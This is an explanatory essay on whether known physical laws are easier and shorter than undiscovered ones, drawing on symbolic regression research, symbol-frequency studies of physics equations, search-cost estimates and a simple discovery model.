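# Why known physical laws are a biased sample of the laws still to be found

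## The argument and the terms it needs

A physical law is a general, testable statement of how physical quantities depend on one another, usually written as an equation. The laws in physics textbooks are the ones people have found with the instruments they had and the quantities they knew how to measure. If those conditions favoured some kinds of law over others, the textbooks hold a biased sample, and the laws still missing from them are probably harder to find. Such a bias would matter in practice because researchers now build computer systems to discover laws, and they mostly test them on laws that people already know.

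Newton's law of gravitation is very simple to use. The force between two bodies is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant with the same value everywhere. Anyone who knows the two masses and the distance can work out the force, and the same equation applies to a falling apple and a planet in orbit.

The formula for friction looks even simpler. The force that resists a sliding block is roughly F = μN, where N is the force pressing the surfaces together and μ is the coefficient of friction. Leonardo da Vinci had this rule in 1493. But nobody has a compact formula that gives μ from a description of the two surfaces, so engineers measure it for each pair of materials. Li, Gumbsch and Greiner (2025) report in *Predicting Friction under Vastly Different Lubrication Scenarios* that these measurements vary by up to 20% between laboratories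 and up to 13% within a single one, even under strictly controlled conditions. They slid a flat steel pin around steel disks whose height varied by less than 2 micrometres over a 132-millimetre track. On one oiled disk, friction was up to 300% higher where the surface rose by about a micrometre.

Friction still follows laws. Li and colleagues could say roughly where on a disk friction would peak, using three conditions: the surface is high there, it curves outward, and the slightly tilted disk is on its way down. For rubber on rough ground, *Rubber Friction* (Persson and Xu, 2025) even reviews a full theory and finds that it compares well with experiments. But that theory needs entire measured curves for the roughness of the ground across many length scales and the stiffness of the rubber across a wide range of frequencies, with adjustments for temperature and strain. Newton's law of gravitation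 needs two masses and a distance. The easy part of friction fits in a formula with two variables and has been known for more than 500 years, but researchers are still working on the rest.

### Terms

Not every true generalisation is a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* gives two well-known examples of true generalisations: no gold sphere is a mile across, and no uranium sphere is either. The gold statement is true by accident, but the uranium statement looks like a law because uranium's critical mass guarantees that such a sphere will never exist. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference. David Lewis's influential answer is that laws belong to the true systems of statements with the best balance of simplicity and strength, where strength is roughly how much information a system gives about the world.

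Lewis's answer makes it hard to claim that known laws are a biased sample. If simplicity is part of what makes something a law, then a long, messy regularity isn't an undiscovered law, and known laws are simple partly by definition. *Laws of Physics* (2023) instead allows that the true law might not be simple, but holds that nobody would then find it believable as the law. That would filter what gets into the textbooks. Asking whether the unknown laws are longer than the known ones requires a definition of law that leaves out length.

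A fundamental law is one that nobody knows how to derive from a deeper law. An effective law holds at a certain scale, or for a certain kind of system, and summarises deeper processes. The friction law F = μN is effective because it summarises what happens at many microscopic points of contact. Newton's law of gravitation was considered fundamental until Einstein's general relativity yielded it as an approximation for weak gravity. Laws are normally approximate. *Laws of Nature*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts the philosopher Michael Scriven's 1959 argument that the laws scientists actually state are, with few exceptions, inaccurate.

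A selection effect is a difference between a sample and its population caused by the sampling method. 4gravitons' *In Defense of the Streetlight* (2019), a post on a physics blog, retells the joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. If he kept a record of every key he found this way, he would conclude that people mostly lose keys under streetlights.

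Symbolic regression is a computer search for a formula that fits given data. In *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2020), the program gets a table in which each row lists some inputs x₁ to xₙ and an output y, and it must find the formula f such that y = f(x₁, …, xₙ). Kepler did this by hand, and it took him four years and about 40 failed attempts to fit an ellipse to the orbit of Mars. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, so a program that tried them all in order could run for longer than the age of the universe. A law's search effort is the amount of work needed to find it among all the candidates.

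A rediscovery test gives a method data that follow a known law and checks whether the method recovers the law. *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (2025) distinguishes such tests from real-world ones, which use measurements for which nobody has a formula yet. Udrescu and Tegmark ran a much larger rediscovery test than the one with Kepler's single orbit, using 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. Their program recovered all 100, while earlier software recovered 71. For Newton's law of gravitation, it started with nine inputs (G, the two masses and six position coordinates) and used their physical units to reduce these to six. It then detected that some coordinates mattered only through their differences, and split the remaining problem into two simpler ones. A table in *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2022) shows that the Feynman list also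 includes the friction law F = μN, but with μ and N given as inputs, so the problem leaves out the hard question of where μ comes from.

### The argument, step by step

1. Laws differ in how hard they are to find. This is an empirical claim, though hardly a controversial one.
2. People tend to find the easier laws first. This is also empirical, and it needs evidence.
3. So the laws people know today are easier, on average, than the laws they don't. This follows from steps 1 and 2.
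4. So a method's success on known laws overstates its likely success on unknown ones. This follows from step 3 only with another empirical premise, that laws which are hard for people are also hard for the method.

As an invented example, suppose there are 100 laws, 50 easy and 50 hard, and people have found 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. The known laws are then 40 easy and 10 hard, and the unknown laws are 10 easy and 40 hard. A program that solves 90% of easy laws and 10% of hard ones will recover 37 of the 50 known laws (74%) but only 13 of the 50 unknown ones (26%). The gap comes entirely from which laws people found first, not from a flaw in the program or cheating on the test.

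That example used "easy" to mean both easy for people and easy for the program. Suppose instead that the program solves half of the laws in each pile, however hard people find them. It then scores 50% on known and unknown laws alike, so the biased sample doesn't distort the estimate. A program that was best at the laws people struggle with would even do better on the unknown ones. So even if physicists did find the easier laws first, a program's score on known laws may not overstate how well it will do on unknown ones.

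The evidence that easier laws are found first is partly by analogy. *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery* (Arbesman, 2009) studied minor planets, mammal species and chemical elements, which are simpler to count than laws. Arbesman used size as a proxy for ease, assuming that larger minor planets and mammals are found sooner, and that heavier elements are harder to find because they are rare and unstable. In all three cases, average ease fell roughly exponentially over time. The exponential curve accounts for 93% of the variation for minor planets, where the average diameter of new finds halved about every 28 years, but only about a third for mammals and elements. We would expect this pattern if easy things are found first, but the difficulty of a law is much vaguer than the diameter of a minor planet. Arbesman also concedes that the decline may partly reflect what was there to find,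 since most mammals are small.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Physics in Biology* (2026) goes further and argues that people would probably have failed to discover the laws of physics if those laws had been more complex, since finding them took the most gifted pioneers to their limits. If that is right, people cannot discover laws above some level of complexity, and such laws are completely absent from the sample. The paper treats it as a remarkable feature of the universe that its laws can be discovered. A sceptic would answer that people could only ever have been impressed by laws they were able to discover.

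Most of the language models tested in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) scored zero at discovering deliberately altered laws. These low scores don't prove the selection effect by themselves, because two other problems would inflate scores on known laws even if all laws were equally hard to discover. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) found that language models reproduce known laws from memory. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) warns that people who build a system know what it is supposed to find and may let that knowledge into the code without noticing.

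### Which undiscovered laws?

Inferring from known laws to unknown ones assumes a pool of laws from which people have drawn only some. It is not clear what is in the pool or how to count it. The philosopher Sylvia Wenmackers's explanation of why mathematics works so well in physics has a similar problem. She attributed the success to selection bias, because people remember the mathematics that found a use, while most pages of pure mathematics never do. *Mathematics Is Physics* (2015) replies that pages are the wrong thing to count, and conjectures that the useful share would be much higher if mathematics were weighted by importance. Laws have no agreed unit either. A claim about the average undiscovered law also means little unless it specifies which laws it covers, and there are at least four possible groups.

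When people think of undiscovered laws, most think of deeper fundamental ones, such as a quantum theory of gravity. There may be only a handful of these, so averages don't help much, and they may well be short. They could remain undiscovered because the decisive experiments are out of reach or the right mathematics doesn't exist yet. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) think it is too early to announce the end of theoretical physics. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, they propose having AI systems look for simple theories in artificial worlds, then seeing whether the successes carry over to the real one. If they don't, the remaining theories may be intrinsically complex or impossible to test. So for fundamental laws, the argument may hold for ease of access but not for length.

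The argument looks strongest for effective laws of complex systems, which include the laws of friction and much of climate science and biology. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) notes that many complex systems have poor models because some of the interaction terms are unknown, and that behaviour at a larger scale needs new terms. *Introduction to Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* (2025) lists the search for such context-bound formulas as one use of symbolic regression. A law can be short when events at one scale barely depend on the details of another, but Shalyt and colleagues point out that scales don't separate this way in much of condensed matter physics, chemistry and biology. People presumably dealt first with the systems whose scales do separate neatly.

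Some complex systems may have no law to find. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, allow for domains where no general law exists, only local mechanisms. A program that finds no general law in such a domain hasn't failed. Philosophers usually take laws in biology and economics to have exceptions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws*.

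Correction terms are additions that make an approximate law more accurate. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, where R is a constant. Accounting for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them gives the van der Waals equation, (p + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT, which needs two new constants, a and b, for each gas. *A naturalist account of the limited, and hence reasonable, effectiveness of mathematics* (2015) holds that every famous equation is the simplest of a bundle of possible forms, and that the simplest form always turns out to be wrong eventually. If so, many corrections remain to be found, and the corrected equations will almost inevitably be longer than the originals because corrections add terms.

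A correction to a known law needn't be harder to search for than the law itself. Someone who already has the ideal gas law only has to look for the next term, which is much easier than starting from nothing. The difficulty is measuring precisely enough to see that a term is missing. Sometimes adding a term isn't enough, as when a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit turned out to require a new theory of gravity.

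The last group is laws in quantities that nobody has defined. Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, describe how chemists before Lavoisier weighed solids and liquids but didn't routinely measure the air around them, so their sums seldom balanced. Lavoisier had to start treating air as something that takes part in reactions before anyone could propose oxygen as an answer. A program called STAHLp later "discovered" oxygen from two beliefs that its builders had chosen with hindsight. Similarly, the nine inputs for gravitation in the Feynman test already reflect Newton's decision that only masses and positions matter.

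A law of this kind might be very short when written in the right quantities but impractically long in the ones people have now. The selection effect could be most severe for such laws, but ordinary rediscovery tests can't measure it. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) notes that even recent interactive physics tests typically come with a known set of relevant variables.

### Finding a law and solving it

A law can be easy to write down and still be very hard to use. The flow of water or slow-moving air follows the Navier–Stokes equations, which date from the 19th century. The main one is

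ρ(∂**u**/∂t + **u**·∇**u**) = −∇p + η∇²**u**,

where **u** is the velocity of the fluid, ρ its density, p the pressure and η the viscosity. It is Newton's "force equals mass times acceleration" for a small piece of fluid: the left side is mass times acceleration, and the right side adds up the push from pressure differences and the drag from neighbouring fluid. A companion equation, ∇·**u** = 0, keeps the volume of each piece constant. That is the whole law, apart from outside forces such as gravity. But in the term **u**·∇**u** the velocity multiplies its own rate of change in space, so motions of one size stir up motions of other sizes, and fast flows break up into eddies within eddies. This is turbulence, and no short formula describes it in detail.

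Trouble predicting turbulence is not evidence that a fundamental law is missing, nor does successful prediction show that a new law has been found. Shalyt and colleagues distinguish new solutions from new laws, and count AI weather forecasting and protein-structure prediction as solutions. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, forecasts from patterns in past data without explicit equations of fluid flow. It is a great achievement, but weak evidence about whether a machine could have come up with the Navier–Stokes equations.

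The line between an unsolved problem and an undiscovered law is blurry for effective laws, because they too are consequences of deeper laws. The known laws of atoms presumably determine how steel slides on steel, so in one sense friction is an unsolved problem. But a compact rule for the friction coefficient μ would still be a discovery, since nobody could read it directly from the equations for atoms. It is more useful to distinguish solving from finding by the researcher's aim. Solving means working out what known equations imply in a particular case, while finding means arriving at a new general statement, whether or not it follows from something deeper.

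It can be hard to tell in advance which of the two a problem calls for. Li and colleagues found signs of chaos in their friction data. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow into large ones, so even a perfect law would not give exact long-range forecasts. Shalyt and colleagues raise a similar doubt about protein folding, which the AI system AlphaFold predicts very well without a formula. Protein folding may have no closed-form equation (one built from finitely many standard operations), or people may have missed the underlying laws.

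## How simple the known equations are

If people tend to find the easier laws first, the equations they already have should be fairly simple. One way to check is to count their symbols. *Statistical patterns in the equations of physics* (Constantin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,101 equations from four collections. In three of the four, the average equation has about 11 symbols, compared with 8 in Newton's law of gravitation.

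### Counting symbols

The complexity of an equation is the number of symbols it takes to write it in a stated notation. Constantin and colleagues count only the right-hand side, which they write as a tree. For Newton's F = Gm₁m₂/r², the tree looks like this:

```
          ÷
        /   \
       ×    square
      / \      |
     G   ×     r
        / \
      m₁   m₂
```

In the tree, each operation sits above its inputs. The 8 symbols are three operations with two inputs each (a division and two multiplications), one operation with a single input (the square) and four endpoints (G, m₁, m₂ and r). Brackets don't count, because the tree already shows the grouping.

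An equation with i two-input operations and j one-input operations has n = 2i + j + 1 symbols. Each two-input operation joins two branches of the equation's tree into one, so the tree has i + 1 endpoints. For gravitation, i = 3 and j = 1, so n = 8.

Planck's radiation formula is a longer example. It gives the energy density of the radiation in a hot enclosure at frequency ν and temperature T:

u = (8πhν³/c³) × 1/(e^(hν/k_BT) − 1),

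where h, c and k_B are constants of nature. The tree has ten two-input operations, three one-input operations (two cubes and an exponential) and eleven endpoints, so the formula has 24 symbols. The count depends slightly on the layout. Putting everything over a single fraction bar gets rid of one division and one "1", which leaves 22 symbols for exactly the same law.

### The four collections

| Collection | Equations | Range of lengths | Average length | Kinds of symbol |
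|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Feynman Lectures on Physics* | 100 | 3–30 | 11.7 | 19 |
| Wikipedia's equations named after people | 78 | 3–62 | 10.8 | 19 |
| Formulas for cosmic inflation | 71 | 7–77 | 19.3 | 23 |
| *Cambridge Handbook of Physics Formulas* | 852 | 2–62 | 11.1 | 40 |

The averages here are each collection's total number of symbols divided by its number of equations.

Udrescu and Tegmark put together the Feynman collection to test their program. They prioritized the most complex equations in the lectures, so the typical closed-form equation there is probably shorter than 11.7 symbols. They also picked 20 harder equations from four other textbooks for being "both famous and complicated", but Constantin and colleagues used only the original 100.

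Those 100 equations represent fewer than 100 separate laws. Eight of them contain the same square root from special relativity, √(1 − v²/c²), in formulas for mass, momentum, energy and other quantities. A few are mathematics rather than physics, such as the bell curve and the distance between two points. *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* (2023) notes as a further limitation that the set treats constants of nature such as G and c as variable inputs, but still describes the set as a comprehensive sample of the forms that physical formulas take.

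Equations named after people are presumably more famous than most, and short equations might be more likely to become famous. But the Cambridge handbook covers nearly all of physics, and its average is almost the same, so fame probably doesn't explain much. Teachability could matter more, because lecturers choose equations that students can follow and handbook editors choose ones that readers can use. A formula with 500 symbols would be unlikely to get into any of these books, however accurate it was.

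The biggest omission is equations with derivatives or integrals, which Constantin and colleagues left out of all four collections. That excludes the Navier–Stokes equations, Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism and the Schrödinger equation of quantum mechanics. The equations that remain are often solutions of such equations in unusually simple cases. For example, the Feynman set includes the electric field of a single point charge, q/(4πεr²), which follows from Maxwell's equations. The field around an irregular charged object also follows from them, but it usually has no closed-form equation, so it could not be counted. The collections are therefore largely limited to problems that have short solutions.

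Constantin and colleagues did not sort the equations by date either, so their counts show that known equations are short, but not that people found the shortest ones first.

### Which symbols the equations use

The study's main finding is how often each kind of symbol appears. All variables count as one kind, whatever they stand for, and all constants of nature count as another. In the Feynman set, variables make up 30% of the symbols, multiplication 22%, division 12%, ordinary numbers 10%, constants of nature 8% and squares 7%. Addition and subtraction account for only about 3% each. Sines, cosines and exponentials are each below 1%.

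In English and many other languages, word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law: the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. The frequency of symbols in physics equations falls much faster. A symbol of rank r has a frequency roughly proportional to e^(−r/3), so each symbol is about 28% less common than the one ranked just above it. In the Feynman set, the 19th most common symbol, the hyperbolic tangent, appears once among 1,173 symbols. If both rules start from the number of variables, the exponential rule predicts about one appearance at that rank, while Zipf's law predicts 18 or 19.

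The evidence also favoured the exponential over steeper versions of Zipf's law, by a factor of more than ten billion in every collection. It favoured the exponential by a factor of at least 600 over the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, a more flexible version with an extra parameter, although the two look about equally good by eye.

The exponential rule fits less well for the rarest symbols. Eleven kinds of symbol, including several special functions such as Bessel and Airy functions, appear exactly once each in the Cambridge handbook. The rule predicts less than one appearance for those eleven ranks combined. Constantin and colleagues acknowledge that a curve with a heavier tail might fit better, but they give these symbols little weight because counts of one or two are very uncertain.

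The comparison with language also depends on what one counts. *Discovering Mathematical Objects of Interest* (2020) compared mathematical writing with Zipf's law by splitting each formula into all the smaller formulas inside it, and noted that this overcounts short ones. Constantin and colleagues avoid this by counting each point on the tree once. But they rank at most 40 kinds of symbol, whereas a language has many thousands of words. Programming languages may be a fairer comparison, since they also have operators such as + and −, and earlier studies found that those do follow Zipf's law.

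To see what chance would produce, the researchers generated 100 random collections of formulas, matching the Feynman set in size and formula length. For each formula, they drew a random tree shape and filled each point with a random symbol of the right type. In long random formulas, two-input operations, one-input operations and endpoints each make up about a third of the symbols, because an even mix allows the most distinct trees. Within each type, all symbols are equally common. In the Feynman equations, only about 12% of the symbols are one-input operations, and some symbols are hundreds of times more common than others.

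The known equations are very unlike random formulas. We can infer little about the unknown laws from this, because they won't be random formulas either. Most random formulas would include operations that no law can, such as adding a mass to a length.

The same pattern appears inside single equations, at least those with more than about 10 symbols. The 24 symbols in Planck's formula include 6 multiplications and 5 constants, but only one exponential and one subtraction. Longer known equations mostly have more of the usual symbols rather than stranger ones. If that were also true of unknown laws, a long one would be hard to find because of the number of possible combinations, even if every symbol were familiar.

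### Formulas that nobody has confirmed

Of the study's collections, the inflation collection comes closest to sampling physics beyond the established laws. Inflation is a proposed burst of extremely rapid expansion in the very early universe, and the inflaton is the field that supposedly drove it. All 71 formulas come from the review *Encyclopaedia Inflationaris* and are proposals for how the inflaton's energy density depends on the field's strength.

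In this collection, frequency falls more slowly with rank, roughly as e^(−r/4). Rarer symbols therefore make up a larger share. It would be tempting to conclude that the laws still to be confirmed use a wider variety of mathematics, but Constantin and colleagues give several more ordinary reasons:

- The formulas typically have only one variable, so variables are a smaller share of the symbols.
- Cosmologists use natural units, which set most constants of nature to 1. This removes many multiplications and divisions. It also makes it easier to form pure numbers, which are what functions such as the exponential act on.
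- Nearly every formula starts with an energy density written as a fourth power, so fourth powers are unusually common.

They add that many of the formulas are speculative, which may give theorists more freedom in combining operations. They also suggest that the rate of decay may change with energy, since inflation would have happened at far higher energies than the physics in the other collections. With only one such collection, nobody can tell these explanations apart.

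The inflation formulas average 19.3 symbols, against about 11 elsewhere, and this difference is harder to explain away. Natural units should make the inflation formulas shorter, and the energy density at the front adds only about three symbols (a constant, a fourth power and a multiplication). So formulas that experiments have not yet ruled out do seem to be longer than those in textbooks.

But these formulas are guesses, and nearly all of them must be wrong, since they describe the same quantity in different ways. The true formula could be one of the shortest. The review was also meant to be comprehensive, so there was less reason to leave out clumsy formulas than there would be in a textbook. The collection shows how complicated physicists' proposals get when there is little data to rule them out. We can't make a real comparison, because that would require a collection of laws nobody has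 found yet.

### How much depends on notation

Even for a known law, the length depends on how one writes it. With the six position coordinates of the Feynman set in place of r, Newton's law of gravitation becomes

F = Gm₁m₂/((x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²).

This version has 20 symbols instead of 8. Both versions describe gravity the same way, but the shorter one uses a distance that someone has already worked out.

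The choice of operations matters as well. Odrzywołek (2026), in *All elementary functions from a single operator*, shows that one operation can replace every button on a scientific calculator. It is eml(x, y) = e^x − ln y, and the only other thing it needs is the number 1. The exponential is eml(x, 1), because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Subtraction is eml(ln x, e^y), with the logarithm and the exponential themselves written out in terms of eml. The shortest versions that Odrzywołek found have these lengths:

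| Expression | Symbols in ordinary notation | Symbols using only eml and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| e^x | 2 | 3 |
| ln x | 2 | 7 |
| x − y | 3 | 11 |
| x × y | 3 | 17 |
| x + y | 3 | 19 |

Changing the notation can change which of two formulas is simpler. Written with eml, the exponential of an exponential of an exponential takes 7 symbols, while the product of two masses takes 17. In ordinary notation, the triple exponential takes 4 symbols and the product takes 3. Eml would be impractical for physics, but the usual operations are also a choice, which people made partly because those operations were useful for the physics and mathematics they already had.

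The Standard Model, the theory of all the known elementary particles and every known force except gravity, is an extreme case. Physicists usually write it as a Lagrangian, an expression from which they can derive the equations for how the particles and forces behave. *CERN's Standard Model formula mug* fits it into four lines: one for the forces, one for how they act on matter, and two for the Higgs boson and how particles get their mass. A more detailed version fills half a page in 12-point type, according to *Discover's The Standard Model*. Thomas Gutierrez, the physicist who transcribed that version from a reference book, noted that he had made a sign error somewhere in it, according to *Symmetry's The deconstructed Standard Model equation*.

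The mug version is short because each letter stands for many quantities. Its first line is −¼F_μν F^μν, where the repeated indices mean that 16 products are added together. For electromagnetism alone, in suitable units, the sum is ½(E² − B²), where the electric field E and the magnetic field B have three components each. On the mug, the same F also covers the weak force and the strong force, including eight types of gluon. The long version also contains some extra terms, such as the "ghosts" that cancel redundancies in the calculations. Neither version includes the values of the roughly 20 constants that physicists have to measure.

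The laws can be written even more briefly. In *The World of Everyday Experience, In One Equation* (2013), the physicist Sean Carroll put the laws behind everyday life into a single equation for a slide. He also mentions Richard Feynman's point that any equation can be written as U = 0 with a suitable definition of U, though the result might not be useful. This moves the complexity into the definition of U. A fair count would include the definitions, but there is no obvious place to stop, since mass and force need defining too.

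Constantin and colleagues used the same rules for all four collections, so it is still informative that the inflation formulas came out longer. But the rules favour laws people already know. As the team points out, expressions that physicists use often, such as hyperbolic functions, tend to acquire compact symbols. Known laws therefore look short partly because people have had time to invent notation for them, while anyone searching for an unknown law has to use the symbols that already exist.

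### Where the pattern might come from

Constantin and colleagues suggest several causes. One is dimensional analysis, the requirement that both sides of an equation have the same units. Physicists can multiply or divide any two quantities, but they can only add quantities of the same kind. The argument of an exponential, logarithm or sine must be a pure number. Planck's formula, for example, takes the exponential of hν/k_BT, one energy divided by another, so a single exponential comes with two multiplications and a division. This would help explain why multiplication is so common and exponentials are so rare.

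Another possible cause is communication. Physicists benefit from standard forms that others can recognise and reuse, and they tend to prefer mathematics they already know. Finally, the pattern might reflect a deeper principle of nature about what physical laws look like, which the researchers call a "meta-law".

These causes have different implications for the laws still to be found. Unknown laws must have consistent units, so any part of the pattern that comes from units should hold for them too, as should any part that comes from nature. But if the pattern comes from physicists' habits, it describes the laws they were inclined to look for and write down, and other laws could be quite different. The cause also affects whether it is wise to steer symbolic regression with the pattern, as Constantin and colleagues propose.

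They outline an experiment in which a computer would start with a population of formulas, change and recombine them at random, and keep those that best fit data from real physical phenomena. Nobody would tell it to prefer formulas that look like physics. If the winning formulas had the same mix of symbols as textbook equations, the pattern could not be merely a matter of convention or efficient communication. The researchers say preliminary experiments support this, but they don't give results.

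*Synthics* (2026) compared the Feynman set of physics equations with 1,000 randomly generated ones, using eight structural features such as the depth of the expression tree and the number of distinct variables. With a standard generator, only two of the eight features passed a statistical test for a match. After the generator was tuned, all eight did. Formulas can therefore closely resemble known physics without describing anything real. A computer search could produce the same resemblance if its settings happened to favour it, so an experiment that used one would need careful design.

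The choice of data is a harder problem. If the computer only gets data on phenomena that physicists have already described with short equations, it will probably find short equations. The data would also cover only variables that people had already chosen to measure. The experiment could remove the effect of how physicists write equations, but not the effect of what they chose to study.

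## Why short laws tend to be found before long ones

There are far more long formulas than short ones, so anyone looking for a long law has more candidates to rule out. Confirming a long law also takes more data. People would therefore tend to find short laws first even if long ones were equally common. Historically, laws were not always found in order of length, because finding a law also takes instruments and concepts that may not be available until later.

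### The number of candidates

The effort needed to find a law depends on how many other formulas there are to try. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) presents a program that tries every possible formula up to a chosen length. The program builds formulas from eight kinds of symbol: one variable, adjustable constants, reciprocals, powers and the four operations of arithmetic. These make 22 formulas with three symbols, 522 with five, 16,302 with seven and 588,562 with nine. Adding two symbols multiplies the number of formulas by about 30, so each extra symbol multiplies it by five or six.

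Many of these are the same formula written differently, such as x + a and a + x. The program generated 5.2 million formulas of up to ten symbols, including some rewritten versions such as 2x for x + x, but only 134,234 were distinct. Removing duplicates saves a lot of work, though the number left still grows exponentially with length.

Desmond (2025) reports in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* that an exhaustive search of formulas with up to ten symbols takes about 200 hours of processor time, and that even a far more powerful computer would add only about one symbol. Better code should raise the limit to about 13. If each added symbol multiplies the work by six, reaching the 24 symbols of Planck's radiation formula would take nearly two billion years of processor time.

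Most programs change and recombine a population of formulas instead of trying every one, which is much faster but can miss even short formulas. Desmond describes a test in which six programs received 100,000 points from a bell curve, with no measurement error. The bell curve, one of the Feynman equations, needs only seven symbols if the program can adjust the constants. The exhaustive program found that version. Another, Operon, found an 11-symbol version with unnecessary constants, and the other four returned approximations.

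Physicists also narrow the search in other ways, such as requiring consistent units. Desmond notes that they more often reach laws through theory than by fitting curves to data, with Planck's formula as a partial exception. The raw number of candidates therefore overstates the work needed to find a long law. But theory helps most when the new law resembles the ones that the theory came from, so physicists would have much less guidance in finding a long law of an unfamiliar kind.

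*Mathematics Is Physics* suggests that what people call elegance in physical laws may be low algorithmic information, meaning that a short computer program can generate them. It then asks why the process of discovery would lead to such laws. One possible answer is that simple candidates take less work to search through, so people who try them first will find simple laws first.

### Longer formulas need more data

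A long enough formula can fit almost any set of data. A polynomial with 20 adjustable constants can pass exactly through any 20 measurements taken at different values of x. Researchers therefore need a rule for how much better a longer formula has to fit before they should prefer it.

Desmond uses the minimum description length principle. Imagine sending someone the data by first sending a formula and then the errors it leaves. The best formula makes the whole message shortest:

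L(D) = L(H) + L(D|H),

where D is the data, H is the formula, L(H) is the length of the formula and L(D|H) is the length of the errors. A formula with k symbols of n different kinds costs k ln n, plus something for its constants. An extra symbol therefore has to make the observed data n times more probable before it pays for itself. In a formula with eight kinds of symbol, each addition has to make the data eight times more probable.

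Desmond applied this rule to the expansion of the universe. In standard cosmology, the expansion rate H follows the Friedmann equation,

H² = H₀²(Ω_Λ + Ω_m(1 + z)³),

where z measures how much the expansion has stretched light on its way to us, and H₀, Ω_Λ and Ω_m are constants. The program can write this with seven symbols by treating 1 + z as the variable and merging constants. But for 32 measurements based on the ages of stars in distant galaxies, the best formula was H² = θ(1 + z)², which has five symbols and one adjustable constant θ. It came out about 1,240 times more probable than the Friedmann equation, and 37 other formulas beat the Friedmann equation too. With 1,590 supernovae, 36 formulas did better, and the best was 136 times more probable.

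The best formulas behave almost identically to the Friedmann equation over the range of the data, and when data are limited the rule favours shorter formulas, so Desmond does not conclude that the equation is wrong. Physicists trust it mainly because it follows from general relativity. Someone with only these measurements would probably have settled on a shorter formula.

Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, worked out when the true formula becomes impossible to identify. They generated data from known formulas, added random errors, and checked whether any other formula gave a shorter description. For one formula and sets of 100 points, the true formula always won when the typical error was below about 0.6, and almost never won when the error was above 2. In the second case, no method could identify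 it from the data alone. For large samples, the true formula is out of reach once the typical error exceeds roughly

s = √(⟨δ²⟩N / (2Δ + (p − 1) ln N)),

where N is the number of points, ⟨δ²⟩ is the variance of the true formula's output, p is its number of constants, and Δ is how much longer it takes to describe than a trivial formula such as y = constant. A longer formula has a larger Δ, so it tolerates less error. For a given level of error, the number of points it needs grows roughly in proportion to Δ. Data requirements therefore grow much more slowly than the number of candidates.

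Kepler's work on Mars shows how much the accuracy of observations can matter. His best circular orbit missed Tycho Brahe's observations by 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. Earlier observations had errors of about that size, so they could not have shown that the circle was wrong.

### What the hardness proof implies

Virgolin and Pissis (2022) proved in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* that no method, however clever, can quickly find the best formula in every case unless P = NP. "Quickly" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists doubt this, but nobody has proved or disproved it.

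The proof turns a known hard puzzle into a symbolic regression problem. The puzzle is to decide whether some given whole numbers, each used as often as needed, can add up to a target. For example, 6, 10 and 15 can add up to 31 (6 + 10 + 15) but not to 29. In the symbolic regression version, 6, 10 and 15 are the inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ in a table with a single row, the target is the output y, and formulas can use only addition. A formula that fits perfectly exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. For a target of 31, it is y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃. A quick method for symbolic regression would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

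Virgolin and Pissis also show that the problem stays NP-hard when formulas can include arbitrary constants. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) argues that their proof has a notable limitation, but reaches the same conclusion using a problem about networks.

The result has limited implications for physics. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and a problem can be NP-hard even if most cases that arise in practice are easy. The proof uses a table with one row and formulas that can only add, which is very unlike a physics experiment. Even the original puzzle is easy when the numbers are small. The proof also doesn't compare short laws with long ones. We can expect long laws to take more work to find because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, but this reasoning applies to methods that have to try a fair share of the candidates.

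Similarly, Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf (2010) proved in *Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard* that finding the equations for how a system changes over time is NP-hard, however much data one collects. They observe that the systems scientists actually encounter are typically much easier, and ask whether some physical principle rules out the hard ones. This could also be a selection effect, because scientists would have struggled to find equations for the hard systems and may have moved on to others.

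### A model of discovery

A simple model shows how differences in search cost could produce a biased sample. Suppose that laws come in classes of difficulty, and that in any year every undiscovered law of class k has the same small chance of discovery, rate_k. The probability that someone has found a given law by time T is then

1 − exp(−rate_k × T).

Suppose there are four classes of 100 laws each, and the laws in each class are ten times harder to find than those in the class before. In a blind search, making a law little more than one symbol longer would make it ten times harder to find.

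| Class | rate × T | Laws found | Laws still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 63 | 37 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 10 | 90 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1 | 99 |

The average class is about 1.5 among the laws found and 3.3 among the rest. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows how many laws there are or how much they differ in difficulty. If laws in all four classes were found at the same rate, the known and unknown laws would be equally difficult on average.

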